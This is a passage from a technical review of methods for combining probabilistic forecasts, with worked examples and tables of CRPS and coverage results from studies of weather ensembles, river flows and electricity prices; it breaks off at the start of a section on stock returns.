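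Frazier, Covey and colleagues (*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, 2023) argue that the puzzle partly reflects weak statistical tests. They simulated a linear pool of two normal forecasts, fitted the weights on half of each sample, and used the other half to test whether the estimated weights were significantly better than fixed ones. When the best weight was 0.25, the test rejected equal weights less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000. When the fixed weight was the best, the test almost never rejected it, although a test at the 5% level should do so about 5% of the time. The usual critical values assume a normal distribution, which the test statistic doesn't follow in this setting.

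Tests comparing estimated and equal weights have low power, so a study that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that they perform equally well. Low power doesn't explain why equal weights so often have the better average score, but estimation error does, at least in short samples. Frazier and colleagues recommend fitting the models and weights in one stage where possible, and report that doing so removed the forecast combination puzzle in a reanalysis of Geweke and Amisano's S&P 500 example.

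### Stable skill and known dependence

In all of these designs, the relationship between the forecasts and the outcomes is the same in the training and test data. In practice, both the models and the things they forecast change. Hendry and Clements show that when the underlying process shifts, a simple average may do better than estimated weights.

In the earlier example of two models with CRPS values of 1.00 and 1.10, the best weights improved on equal weights by only 0.006. If the models then swap places and the weights stay the same, the pool's score is 0.019 worse than with equal weights. Even without estimation error, the ranking would have to hold more than three-quarters of the time for those weights to beat equal weights on average.

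Dependence between forecasts is a harder problem. In Gneiting and Ranjan's simulation, the coefficients of the best combined mean added up to 1.52 because the private signals were independent and each carried real information about the outcome. If the forecasters' differences were only noise around a shared estimate, the same coefficients would exaggerate every combined forecast by about half. Real models often share data and methods, and the record of their forecasts may be too short to distinguish new information from noise.

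## Tests on archived weather and river forecasts

An archive of past forecasts lets researchers test combination rules on real outcomes instead of simulated ones. They can fit a rule to some of the forecasts and score it on the rest, but unlike in a simulation, they cannot calculate the best achievable score. Weather archives suit this well because forecasts are issued daily for hundreds of places and the outcomes are known within days. Doing well on these tests is somewhat easier than doing well in real time, because researchers already have the outcomes when they choose models and settings.

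### Post-processing with EMOS

Raw weather ensembles are usually biased and too narrow, so meteorologists correct them before or after combining them. A standard method is ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which replaces the ensemble with a single distribution from a familiar family. For temperature this is a normal distribution:

N(a + b·f̄, c + d·s²)

Here f̄ is the mean of the ensemble members and s² is their variance. The forecaster chooses a, b, c and d to minimize the average CRPS over a recent training period and refits them as new outcomes arrive. The parameters a and b correct bias, while c and d correct the spread. If the ensemble's spread does not help predict which days are hard to forecast, d will be close to zero.

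Suppose the ensemble has mean 12°C and variance 1, and the fitted values are a = −0.5, b = 1, c = 1.5 and d = 1. The EMOS forecast is then N(11.5, 2.5), with a 90% interval of 8.9°C to 14.1°C. A normal distribution with the ensemble's mean and variance would give 10.4°C to 13.6°C.

Post-processing often corrects ensemble forecasts by a large amount. Lakatos (2026), in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, used EMOS to post-process two-day temperature forecasts from ECMWF's 50-member ensemble at 69 German stations. Intervals that should have contained 96% of outcomes contained 58% before post-processing and 95% after. Their average width rose from 3.0°C to 7.3°C, and the CRPS fell by 13%.

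EMOS requires the forecaster to pick a family of distributions, and for some variables there is no obvious choice. Wind speed can't be negative, so forecasters use skewed distributions or a normal distribution cut off at zero. Precipitation is often exactly zero, so forecasters commonly use a distribution that extends below zero and assign all the probability below zero to a dry day.

### Two distributions from one weather ensemble

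Baran and Lerch tested whether combining two EMOS models that use different distribution families is better than choosing between them. For wind, they used a truncated normal distribution, which suits ordinary speeds, and a log-normal distribution, whose heavier tail suits high winds. For precipitation, they used a shifted gamma distribution and a generalized extreme value distribution.

The US data were 48-hour forecasts for 2008 from an eight-member ensemble, covering 101 western stations for wind and 75 for precipitation. The Hungarian data came from an 11-member ensemble and covered ten cities, over nine months for wind and nine weeks for precipitation. Baran and Lerch fitted the EMOS models and the combinations on rolling windows of 30 to 70 days.

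They combined each pair in five ways: the linear pool, a plug-in version of it that needs less computation, the spread-adjusted pool, the beta-transformed pool and the Bayesian mixture of beta transformations. For wind, they also fitted a mixture of the two distributions, estimating its weight and all the EMOS parameters together. The table shows the mean CRPS, in metres per second for wind and millimetres for precipitation.

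| Forecast | US wind | Hungarian wind | US precipitation | Hungarian precipitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw ensemble | 1.353 | 0.804 | 2.884 | 0.269 |
| Truncated normal or shifted gamma | 1.114 | 0.735 | 2.198 | 0.258 |
| Log-normal or extreme value | 1.113 | 0.740 | 2.227 | 0.264 |
| Linear pool | 1.111 | 0.735 | 2.189 | 0.259 |
| Linear pool, plug-in | 1.111 | 0.735 | 2.189 | 0.262 |
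| Spread-adjusted pool | 1.111 | 0.737 | 2.190 | 0.263 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 1.110 | 0.738 | 2.184 | 0.261 |
| Bayesian beta mixture | 1.106 | 0.738 | 2.288 | 0.267 |
| Jointly fitted mixture | 1.100 | 0.731 | – | – |

Post-processing accounted for nearly all of the improvement. For US wind forecasts, it reduced the CRPS by 18%, and the best of the five combinations reduced it by only another 0.6%. The combinations performed statistically significantly better than their components, but did not differ significantly from one another.

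The gain was small because both components came from the same ensemble and therefore made similar forecasts. The linear pool's score for US wind was about 0.0025 below the average of its components, so the disagreement term was about 0.2% of the score. Combining improved calibration because the two EMOS models had opposite errors at high and low wind speeds, which largely cancelled. All the combinations had nearly flat PIT histograms.

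On the Hungarian data, no combination beat the better component. The linear pool matched it for wind, but the spread-adjusted and beta-transformed pools did slightly worse than the linear pool for both variables, even though each includes the linear pool as a special case. Baran and Lerch suspect overfitting. A Hungarian training window contained at most 430 wind forecasts, compared with up to about 3,000 in the US data.

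The Bayesian mixture had the best score of the five for US wind and the worst for precipitation in both countries. Baran and Lerch had to adapt it to handle outcomes of exactly zero, an adaptation they regard as provisional. Its advantage over the linear pool was also much smaller than Bassetti and colleagues had reported for wind at a single station.

The jointly fitted mixture was best for wind in both countries. In a joint fit, one distribution can describe ordinary winds and the other strong ones, whereas separately fitted models must each describe every outcome. The result agrees with the large-sample theory on fitting models and weights together. Baran and Lerch abandoned the joint fit for precipitation, however, after the optimization ran into problems in early tests.

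### Neural networks trained from different starting points

A neural network can do the same job as EMOS with many more inputs. Its training starts from random numbers, so training it twice on the same data produces two slightly different forecasts. The differences are essentially noise, so by the earlier argument about sampling noise, quantile averaging should work better here than the linear pool.

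Schulz and Lerch (2022), in *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles*, tested combined forecasts of wind gusts in Germany up to 18 hours ahead. They used three types of neural network. One produced the parameters of a standard distribution, another a flexible quantile function, and the third the probabilities of a fixed set of bins. For each type and lead time, they trained 100 networks, then combined random selections of 2 to 40 of them with equal weights.

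They extended quantile averaging with a shift a and a scale b:

Q(τ) = a + b × (1/n) Σ Qᵢ(τ)

They compared four versions: the plain average (a = 0 and b = 1), one with a fitted shift a, one with a fitted scale b, and one with both fitted. The scale stretches the distribution from zero rather than from its own centre, so it changes the mean as well as the spread. For example, b = 1.1 turns a forecast with mean 20 and standard deviation 3 into one with mean 22 and standard deviation 3.3. A shift of −2 would restore the mean, but only for forecasts centred on 20.

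For the first two types of network, the linear pool improved on the average CRPS of the individual networks by up to 1.6%. All four versions of quantile averaging did better, and the two with a fitted shift did best. The ranking was the same for the bin networks, but fitting both parameters had a clearer advantage there because those networks had larger systematic errors to correct.

The linear pool was less sharp than the individual networks, as the theory predicts. For networks that output a standard distribution, it had the widest intervals of all the methods, and its nominal 90% intervals exceeded their target coverage by the most. Fitting a shift also had a drawback, because the observed values were somewhat lower in the test data than in the data used to estimate the shift. As a result, the versions with the best CRPS also had the largest average bias.

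Schulz and Lerch also ran simulations in which the true distribution was known. When the networks used the right family of distributions and were already well calibrated, quantile averaging closed up to 12.5% of the gap in CRPS between the average network and the true distribution, while the linear pool closed at most 2.5%. The linear pool did better when the outcomes were skewed but the networks could only produce normal distributions, because it can take other shapes, whereas an average of normal quantiles is still normal.

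Most of the improvement came from the first 10 networks, and there was little more after 20. For the linear pool, the CRPS identity explains why. If every pair of networks disagrees by the same average amount C, the disagreement term for n equally weighted networks is

D = (1 − 1/n) × C/2

Two networks therefore give half of the largest possible gain, 10 give 90% and 20 give 95%. The same diminishing returns apply to any group of equally good models that all disagree to the same extent.

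Schulz and Lerch recommend quantile averaging only for networks that share a design and training data. They suggest that a linear pool may better represent the possible outcomes if the components use different models or inputs.

### Combining physics-based and AI weather models

The gains are larger when the components are different weather models. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues, from the University of Exeter and the Met Office, pooled temperature forecasts for more than 100 UK sites from November 2024 to January 2025. They combined the Met Office's physics-based regional model, MOGREPS-UK (18 ensemble members), with ECMWF's AI model, AIFS-CRPS (50 members). At each of 41 thresholds from −10°C to 30°C, they calculated the share of each model's members above the threshold, then averaged the two shares, giving the better model 80% of the weight.

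MOGREPS-UK was better than the AI model from one to four days ahead but worse at five days. The blend had a better average CRPS than either model at all five lead times. The results were similar for wind speed, and the blend also beat both models' temperature forecasts in July 2025.

Blending MOGREPS-UK with ECMWF's physics-based model instead of AIFS-CRPS worked almost as well, so the benefit didn't depend on including an AI model. Two days ahead, this blend's disagreement term was about 11% of the CRPS, compared with 12% and 9% for the other two pairs. The blend of the two ECMWF models was the worst at almost every lead time, mainly because it lacked MOGREPS-UK, the most accurate model at most lead times. A blend of all three models, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, did best.

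A weak component can still help when the disagreement term is 12% of the blend's score. Under 80/20 weights, the blend beats the better model as long as the gap between the two models' scores is less than five times the disagreement term, or 60% of the blend's score. The weights may also have been too unequal, because giving the better model 80% is optimal only if the gap is about 45% of the blend's score. For any smaller gap, the best weight is closer to one half.

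Sop Nkuiate and colleagues decided which model was better using scores from the evaluation period itself. A forecaster working in real time couldn't have done that, so the test overstates the blend's performance, though probably only slightly. Giving the 80% weight to the worse model leaves the disagreement term unchanged and worsens the blend's score by 0.6 times the gap between the models' scores. A forecaster would be most likely to make this mistake when that gap, and therefore the loss, was small.

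The researchers also didn't adjust the scores for ensemble size. Estimating a distribution from m independent members worsens the expected CRPS of a calibrated forecast by a fraction 1/m, or 5.6% for 18 members and 2% for 50. If both models issued the same calibrated distribution, an 80/20 blend would lower the 18-member penalty to about 3.6%. Some of the blend's advantage over MOGREPS-UK may therefore come from having more members rather than from using a different model.

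A separate experiment tested calibration before and after blending AIFS-CRPS and the Met Office's global model with equal weights. It used October 2024 to train EMOS. Applying EMOS to each model improved the blend, and applying it again to the blended forecast improved it further, especially at short lead times. This fits the earlier result on pools of calibrated forecasts. In the main experiment, the raw ensembles were too narrow, so the extra width from pooling was useful.

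The Australian Bureau of Meteorology ran a similar test with a fairer choice of weights. In *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025) combined two physics-based ECMWF forecasts (a high-resolution single run and an ensemble), then added a single-run version of the AI model. They forecast temperature, dew point and wind speed up to ten days ahead and checked the results at 569 weather stations over about 16 weeks in 2024.

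A single run gives one number, so Trotta and colleagues first had to turn it into probabilities. They gave each threshold a provisional probability based on its distance from the forecast value, then corrected these probabilities using the previous 30 days of forecasts and outcomes.

The data were divided into two halves, and the weights fitted on each half were used to blend the forecasts in the other. The best weights jumped from hour to hour, partly because of noise, so they were smoothed across lead times. No forecast was scored with weights fitted to its own half, but the weights applied to the first half were fitted to later outcomes.

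The blend of the two physics-based forecasts scored about the same as the better of them. Adding the AI model to this blend significantly improved the overall CRPS. The addition helped even where the AI model was less accurate than one of the physics-based forecasts.

At 12 hours, the only lead time for which Trotta and colleagues show calibration results, the blends were no better calibrated than their components, and the three-model blend was less sharp than the two-model blend. Each component had already been calibrated, but the researchers didn't recalibrate the blends. They also chose the weights by the squared error of the mean forecast rather than by the CRPS.

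### Short records and missing forecasts

Some weather events, such as the first hard freeze of autumn, happen only once a year, which leaves very few past outcomes for fitting a combination of forecasts. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* describes a test at 103 sites in Norway and neighbouring areas, using forecasts for 1999 to 2018. The test combined a seasonal forecast with about 150 members, issued on 1 September, and an 11-member forecast issued on 30 September that ended on 15 November. For each site and year, the researchers fitted the combination to the other 19 years.

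The scores below are equivalent to the CRPS. The Gaussian pool converts each probability to a standard normal quantile, averages these quantiles, and corrects the average with a fitted shift and spread.

| Forecast | With post-processing | Without post-processing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past freeze dates only | 0.0753 | 0.0753 |
| Seasonal forecast | 0.0748 | 0.0941 |
| Shorter-range forecast | 0.0854 | 0.1239 |
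| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.0747 | 0.0918 |
| Linear pool, fitted weights | 0.0723 | 0.0837 |
| Gaussian pool, three parameters | 0.0762 | 0.0772 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 0.0760 | 0.0745 |

With post-processed inputs, the linear pool with fitted weights did best, 3% better than the seasonal forecast alone. The three-parameter pools did worse than the seasonal forecast, probably because 19 years are too few to estimate their parameters reliably. Without post-processing, the order was reversed. The extra parameters helped correct the large errors in the raw forecasts, and only the beta-transformed pool beat a forecast based on the record of past freeze dates.

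In this study, the fitted weights beat equal weights despite the short record. One source was clearly worse overall, and its usefulness varied from place to place. On the coast, the freeze often comes after the shorter-range forecast has ended, and the fitted pools there put more weight on the seasonal forecast. The result was also better than the study's simulations had suggested. With 20 training years and one source much weaker than the other, no simulated combination beat the better source.

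The set of available forecasts can also change with the lead time. Kirkwood, Economou and colleagues (2020) faced this problem with Met Office forecasts of road surface temperature in *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times*. Many models cover the next few hours, but only one reaches seven days ahead, so the disagreement between models falls to zero at the longest range, where the true uncertainty is greatest. The width of a linear pool would therefore depend partly on how many models were available.

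Kirkwood and colleagues estimated each model's typical errors at each lead time from the previous 14 days and used them to turn its forecast into a distribution. They then averaged the quantiles of these distributions with equal weights. Overall, the 95% intervals contained 94.7% of outcomes in 200 test cases, but the forecasts were too wide at the shortest lead times and too narrow at the longest.

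Kirkwood and colleagues combined forecasts by quantile averaging, and the result had a better CRPS than the raw model output. This is weak evidence for quantile averaging because they didn't compare the combined forecast with a linear pool or with the individual post-processed models, so the improvement could have come entirely from post-processing. In preliminary experiments, weighting the models by skill made a negligible difference.

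River forecasters also have to combine single runs with ensembles. *Combining quantile forecasts and predictive distributions of streamflows* (2017) compared Bayesian model averaging, EMOS and the beta-transformed pool on about five years of forecasts for the Sihl River in Switzerland. Bogner, Liechti and Zappa concluded that a proper combination method matters for managing floods and water resources. Five years on one river include few severe floods, so the study is a limited test of the upper tail, which matters most for flood warnings.

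### Weights used at new locations

All these tests used places with past observations, but people also need forecasts for places without a weather station. Lakatos tested whether combination weights also work at such places, using two-day temperature forecasts for 99 German stations from March to December 2016. Lakatos fitted the models and weights to observations from 69 stations and treated the other 30 as places without observations.

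One component of Lakatos's linear pool was a version of EMOS with many inputs, fitted separately at each station. Stations without observations used the parameters from the most similar station with observations. The other component was one of three neural networks, each trained on all 69 stations together. Lakatos chose the pool's weights by the CRPS over the previous 60 days. A second version of the pool used separate weights for low, medium and high altitudes.

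| Network | Stations | Local EMOS alone | Network alone | Linear pool | Pool with altitude weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple network | Observed | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.755 | 0.755 |
| Transformer | Observed | 0.782 | 0.760 | 0.734 | 0.734 |
| Graph network | Observed | 0.782 | 0.769 | 0.740 | 0.739 |
| Simple network | Unobserved | 1.066 | 0.874 | 0.905 | 0.881 |
| Transformer | Unobserved | 1.066 | 0.869 | 0.871 | 0.861 |
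| Graph network | Unobserved | 1.066 | 0.945 | 0.922 | 0.909 |

At the observed stations, every pool beat its better component by more than 3%. Baran and Lerch, who also combined distributions based on a single weather ensemble, found much smaller gains. Lakatos's components were trained differently, one on each station's own history and the other on all stations at once.

At the unobserved stations, local EMOS was much worse than the networks, but the pool still used weights from places where it was good. The ordinary pool lost to the network alone in two of the three cases. Altitude weights improved every pool significantly, yet the simple network alone still beat its pool. (One passage in the paper says that the altitude-weighted pool won in all three cases, but the scores and the paper's own discussion give two.)

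## Tests on archived electricity prices

Electricity prices are a harder test than temperatures. A day-ahead auction sets the price for each hour of the next day, so the archive grows by 24 outcomes a day. Supply must constantly match demand and electricity is hard to store, so a windless evening or a power station outage can multiply the price. Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, report that Britain's median price stayed within a band of about £18 per megawatt-hour (MWh) from 2023 to 2025, while the highest price of the year rose from £260 to £620 and the number of hours with negative prices rose from 86 to 149.

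Fuel costs and shocks such as the pandemic also change how prices behave, which tests whether weights fitted to past data are still useful. Forecasters issue all 24 of a day's hourly forecasts at once from the same information, so the errors within a day are related and the hours are not independent observations. Researchers therefore usually add up each day's scores before testing for significance, which gives 365 observations a year.

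### Quantile regression averaging

For years, most electricity price models produced only point forecasts. Nowotarski and Weron (2013), in *Computing electricity spot price prediction intervals using quantile regression and forecast averaging*, proposed a way to turn several of them into a distribution. If p₁, …, p_N are the models' point forecasts for an hour, the combined quantile at level τ is

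Q(τ) = w₁(τ)p₁ + … + w_N(τ)p_N

Each quantile level has its own regression, whose weights minimize the total quantile loss over past prices. Running the regression at 99 levels approximates a full distribution.

The spread comes from weights that differ between quantile levels. Suppose two models forecast €40 and €50, and the fitted weights are 0.5 and 0.3 at the 5% level, 0.5 and 0.5 at the median, and 0.6 and 0.7 at the 95% level. The combined forecast has a median of €45 and a 90% interval from €35 to €59. The weights at each level don't have to sum to 1. If the regression includes a constant, about 5% of the past prices will fall below the fitted 5% quantile, so the method corrects bias and spread while combining the forecasts.

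Weron (2015), in *Advances in probabilistic forecasting*, points out that a weighted average of several variables' 5% quantiles is generally not the 5% quantile of their weighted average. Ordinary quantile averaging does not correct for this difference, whereas quantile regression averaging (QRA) avoids the problem by fitting each quantile directly to the outcomes.

Because the regressions are separate, the fitted quantiles can cross. For example, the 40% quantile might be €52 and the 50% quantile €50, which is impossible for a distribution. The usual remedy is to sort the values, giving €50 and €52. Sorting never increases the total quantile loss. If the price turns out to be €51, the two losses add up to 1.1 before sorting and 0.9 after.

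Nowotarski and Weron tested QRA on hourly prices for a New Jersey utility, using 12 models and 114 days from September 2011 to January 2012. They compared it with two of the individual models and with two ways of averaging the point forecasts. They built the intervals for these four methods from past errors.

| Method | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals, $/MWh |
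| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard autoregression | 69.7% | 96.1% | 21.3 |
| Best individual model in earlier work | 56.5% | 94.2% | 20.7 |
| Simple average of point forecasts | 58.6% | 94.4% | 25.7 |
| Weighted average of point forecasts | 56.4% | 93.6% | 26.2 |
| QRA | 53.6% | 92.1% | 21.1 |

QRA had the most accurate coverage, but it was not clearly better than the best individual model, whose 90% intervals were slightly narrower on average and still contained more of the outcomes. Prices were less volatile in the test period than before it, which may be why every method's intervals were too wide. A proper score would have helped settle the comparison, but Nowotarski and Weron judged the intervals by coverage and width.

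The regressions also had little tail data. At the start of the test, each hour had about 220 days of past forecasts, and only about 11 of those days' prices would fall below a 5% quantile, which is a weak basis for estimating 12 weights.

Stronger evidence came from the 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition, which scored all entrants by quantile loss on the same data. The top two teams in the electricity price track used variants of QRA. But each team also chose its own models and inputs, so the ranking doesn't show how much the combination method contributed.

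Researchers later tried variants with fewer weights. In *Probabilistic forecasting of electricity spot prices using Factor Quantile Regression Averaging*, Maciejowska, Nowotarski and Weron replaced a large set of point forecasts with a few principal components, weighted sums that capture most of the variation among the forecasts. On British prices from 2010 to 2012, the 90% intervals had an interval score of 25.11, compared with 25.40 for ordinary QRA and 27.66 for an autoregressive benchmark. Uniejewski and Weron instead penalized large weights, which reduced the quantile loss on Polish and Nordic prices by 2% to 3% relative to the best unpenalized version.

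### CRPS learning

QRA re-estimates its weights from a whole window of past data. *CRPS Learning* (Berrisch and Ziel, 2021) introduced a method that starts from complete distributions and adjusts the weights a little after each outcome. Like QRA, it gives each model a separate weight at every quantile level, but its weights are never negative and sum to 1.

An example from their simulations shows why a model might need different weights at different quantile levels. The outcomes follow N(0, 1), and the two models forecast N(−1, 1) and N(3, 4). With a weight of 0.75 on the first model at every level, the quantile average has the right mean, but its standard deviation is 1.25 instead of 1. A weight that rises from 0.58 at the 5% level to 0.75 at the median and 0.82 at the 95% level gives exactly the right distribution.

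For each new forecast, the method works as follows:

1. Average the components' quantiles at each level with that level's current weights, and sort the results if they cross. The weights are equal at the start.
2. When the outcome y arrives, calculate how much each component would have helped. At level τ, this is r = (1{y ≤ q} − τ)(q − qᵢ), where q is the combined quantile and qᵢ is the component's. A positive r means that moving q towards qᵢ would have reduced the loss.
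3. Raise the weights of components with positive r and lower the others. In simplified form, this multiplies each weight by exp{ηr(1 − ηr)} and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The learning rate η falls as the sum of past r² grows, so noisy results change the weights less.
4. Smooth the weights across neighbouring levels. The more smoothing, the closer the weights are to being the same at every level.

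Steps 2 and 3 are a version of Bernstein online aggregation. Suppose two equally weighted models put the 90% quantile at €60 and €40, so the combined quantile is €50. If the price is €55, r is 9 for the first model and −9 for the second. With η = 0.02, the first model's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.59, which would move the combined quantile to €51.8. If the price is €45, r is −1 for the first model and 1 for the second, and the first model's weight falls only to 0.49. Prices below the 90% quantile should be nine times as common as prices above it, so the unequal adjustments balance when the combined quantile has the right coverage.

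Berrisch and Ziel prove that, with high probability, the method's average expected CRPS approaches or beats that of the best fixed weights, even if those weights differ by level. The shortfall shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of outcomes, so halving it takes about four times as much data. The shortfall against the best single component at each level shrinks faster, but the proof requires stricter conditions, including a limited range of possible outcomes.

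The proof doesn't cover smoothing or the optional exponential forgetting, which discounts old results so that the weights can adapt to changes in the models' performance.

The first test on real data used 1,841 days of European carbon allowance prices and five models. Compared with equal weights, constant weights learned in the same way improved the CRPS by 0.118 (in units of 0.0001), and smoothed weights that varied by level improved it by 0.182. Only the second improvement was significant at the 5% level. Quantile regression with unrestricted weights, refitted to the latest 30 days, was worse than equal weights by about 3.5 in the same units. Thirty days of data are far too few to estimate five unrestricted weights at each of 99 levels.

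*Multivariate Probabilistic CRPS Learning with an Application to Day-Ahead Electricity Prices* (Berrisch and Ziel, 2023) extended the method so that weights also vary by hour of the day, smoothed across neighbouring hours. The paper combined forecasts of German prices from eight neural networks. Each network's forecasts were given 2,376 weights, one for each combination of 99 levels and 24 hours. The table shows the average CRPS over 554 days from June 2019 to December 2020. The values are on half the usual scale because the paper leaves out the factor of 2.

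| Forecast | CRPS | Improvement over equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best single network | 1.374 | −6.1% |
| Equal weights | 1.295 | – |
| Learned weights, constant across levels and hours | 1.2933 | 0.1% |
| Learned weights for each level and hour | 1.2936 | 0.1% |
| The same, with smoothing | 1.2918 | 0.2% |
| The same, with forgetting | 1.2855 | 0.7% |
| The same, with smoothing and forgetting | 1.2845 | 0.8% |

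Equal weights achieved most of the gain, as in many earlier comparisons. The best version improved on them by a further 0.8%, which was statistically significant, and nearly all of this came from forgetting. The weights changed noticeably around March 2020, when Germany introduced strict measures against COVID-19. But reacting very quickly, by following whichever network had just done best, gave a CRPS of 1.375, no better than the best single network.

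The results don't show whether the weights needed to vary by level and hour. Without forgetting or smoothing, thousands of separate weights did no better than constant ones, and Berrisch and Ziel didn't test constant weights with forgetting. The learned weights differed most in the centre of the distribution and stayed close to equal in the tails.

Learning the weights barely improved calibration. Coverage differed little between the combination methods and was significantly wrong at some hours, especially at night. Quantiles crossed on all 554 days without smoothing and on 67 days with smoothing and forgetting, so the sorting step remained necessary.

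### Accuracy and trading profit

A lower CRPS helps a trader only if it leads to better decisions. Nitka and Weron (2023), in *Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices*, tested this with a simulated battery on the German market, over the same 554 days. They averaged the quantiles of four neural networks and two forecasts from other models, using either equal weights or CRPS learning.

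The battery buys electricity in the hour with the lowest forecast median and sells in a later hour with a high forecast median. Charging and discharging are each 90% efficient. If it buys at €30 per MWh and sells at €50, storing 1 MWh costs €33.33 and selling the 0.9 MWh left after discharging earns €45, for a profit of €11.67.

The trader takes the price limits for its orders from the forecast. At a "risk appetite" (Nitka and Weron's term) of 0.8, the trader buys at no more than the 90% quantile for the buying hour and sells at no less than the 10% quantile for the selling hour. Despite the name, a higher value makes the trader more cautious, because a trade has to look profitable even at less favourable prices.

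The table gives total profits for the combination with the lowest CRPS and for the same models with equal weights.

| Risk appetite | Quantiles used as limits | Profit with equal weights | Profit with CRPS learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 25% and 75% | €12,210 | €11,924 |
| 0.6 | 20% and 80% | €12,225 | €12,138 |
| 0.7 | 15% and 85% | €12,115 | €11,995 |
| 0.8 | 10% and 90% | €11,922 | €11,931 |
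| 0.9 | 5% and 95% | €10,409 | €10,911 |

The combination with the lowest CRPS was significantly more accurate than every other forecast in the study, but equal weights gave the highest profit, €12,225. A trader with perfect foresight would have made €13,587, and one who always bought at hour 3 and sold at hour 19, the best fixed hours in hindsight, would have made €8,048. For profit, the choice between the two weighting methods therefore mattered much less than having a good forecast.

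Nitka and Weron conclude that the gain in accuracy mostly didn't lead to higher profit, but their full results are more mixed. They compared the two methods for six sets of models at five risk appetites, and CRPS learning earned more in 16 of the 30 cases. It earned more in all 12 cases at risk appetites of 0.8 and 0.9, but in only one of the 12 at 0.5 and 0.6, where profits were generally higher.

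Nitka and Weron suggest that equal weights did better because CRPS learning was less accurate at the lowest few percentiles. That can't be the direct cause, since none of the orders used a quantile below 5%. The trades depended on the ranking of the medians and on two other quantiles, but the CRPS covers all levels and hours, including many that never affected a trade. Some of the differences may also be luck, since €87 over 18 months is tiny, and Nitka and Weron didn't test the profits for significance.

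The study also used CRPS learning without forgetting, and forgetting produced most of Berrisch and Ziel's gain on German prices. Its conclusion that the extra computation wasn't worthwhile seems too harsh. CRPS learning took about 500 times as long as equal weights, but still less than 20 seconds for the whole test period.

Combining more diverse models improved both accuracy and profit. The two forecasts added to the most accurate combination were the worst in the study on their own, but they came from linear models instead of neural networks. With equal weights, adding them raised profits at all five risk appetites.

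### Price spikes and conformal prediction

Average scores and profits mostly reflect ordinary hours, but a retailer or power station can lose a lot in a few extreme ones. Agrawal and O'Sullivan therefore examined coverage during price spikes. They forecast British prices for every hour of 2025, using only information available at 09:20 the previous day.

The tests compared two ways of improving a model's intervals. The first was QRA with the models' quantiles as inputs instead of point forecasts. The second was conformal prediction, which moves the ends of an interval by an amount based on past errors so that its average coverage matches the stated level. For instance, if 5% of prices in the past 60 days were more than £2 above the upper end of the interval, the method raises every upper end for the next day by £2.

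The main components were a neural network that processes prices in sequence (an LSTM) and a quantile regression forest, which takes its quantiles from prices in past hours with similar conditions. A third component applied QRA to point forecasts from a standard linear model. Agrawal and O'Sullivan applied conformal prediction to the LSTM, the best model in the development period. All figures below are for 90% intervals.

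| Forecast | Overall coverage | Coverage above £150 (123 hours) | Coverage above £200 (52 hours) | Average width | Interval score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 89.5% | 51% | 12% | £32.5 | 51.2 |
| LSTM with conformal prediction | 90.0% | 55% | 19% | £34.1 | 51.7 |
| Forest | 91.7% | 76% | 71% | £36.6 | 47.8 |
| Linear model | 89.3% | 28% | 6% | £37.4 | 71.2 |
| QRA of all three models | 90.0% | 79% | 65% | £32.8 | 44.1 |

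The CRPS values of the LSTM (5.59) and the forest (5.85) were not statistically significantly different, but the LSTM's intervals contained only 6 of the 52 prices above £200, while the forest's contained 37. Such prices are rare in the training data, and the LSTM's smooth upper quantiles stayed too close to normal levels. The forest can reproduce past spikes, but it cannot forecast a price above the highest in its training data, which covers the previous 364 days.

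Conformal prediction brought overall coverage to exactly 90%, but covered only four more of the 52 extreme hours. It widened the interval by the same amount at every hour of the day, so it couldn't widen it more when a spike was likely. Its interval score was slightly worse than that of the uncorrected LSTM, because the penalty for the extra width was larger than the improvement from the extra coverage.

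QRA covered 34 of the 52 hours with intervals almost as narrow as the LSTM's. Its CRPS of 5.14 was 8% better than the LSTM's, a significant difference. The fitted weights were generally larger for the forest in both tails and for the LSTM in the centre. Varying the weights by level made sense here because the models had different strengths, whereas the eight German networks were much more alike. QRA still covered slightly fewer of the extreme hours than the forest alone.

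The coverage figures for high prices need careful reading because the hours are selected by their outcome. Even a perfect forecaster's 90% intervals should miss 5% of prices on the high side, about 438 hours a year, and those misses will tend to be among the highest prices. Perfect forecasts therefore needn't cover 90% of the prices above £200, and a forecaster could cover all of them by making every interval enormous. Agrawal and O'Sullivan discuss this problem and fixed their thresholds in advance, but fixing the thresholds doesn't remove the problem. The 52 hours also aren't independent, since high prices often occur in consecutive hours.

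Quantile loss at the 95% level is a safer comparison because it counts every hour. It was 1.39 for the LSTM, 1.22 for the forest and 1.15 for QRA, which supports the conclusion that the forest had better upper quantiles than the LSTM and that combining the models improved them further. But the study has no equally weighted combination, so it doesn't show how much of QRA's gain came from the fitted weights.

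The result for conformal prediction applies to a simple version of the method and to a model whose 90% intervals already had nearly the right coverage. Other versions scale the correction by how uncertain each hour is. In Kath and Ziel's earlier test on Nordic prices, one such method's nominal 90% intervals contained 89.5% to 90.3% of outcomes, while QRA's contained 80.9%. Fitted weights can thus leave the combined intervals too narrow, an error that conformal prediction can correct.

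Forecasters can also use the two methods together. *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices* (2024) recommends using adaptive methods such as conformal prediction to turn any forecast into a robust interval when events disrupt the market. Lipiecki and colleagues combined QRA with conformal prediction and isotonic distributional regression, and forecast German and Spanish prices better than a distributional neural network did.

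## Tests on economic, business and mixed time series

The number of past outcomes limits how much a forecaster can learn about combination weights, and this number varies widely across economic and business datasets. A stock index has about 250 outcomes a year and quarterly inflation has four, while a large retailer records daily sales for thousands of products.

### Daily stock returns

Geweke and Amisano's S&P 500 pool beat its best single model by about 0.007 of log score per day, even though some of the models given weight were clearly inferior on their own. A two-model example from Gneiting and Ranjan helps show how this can happen.

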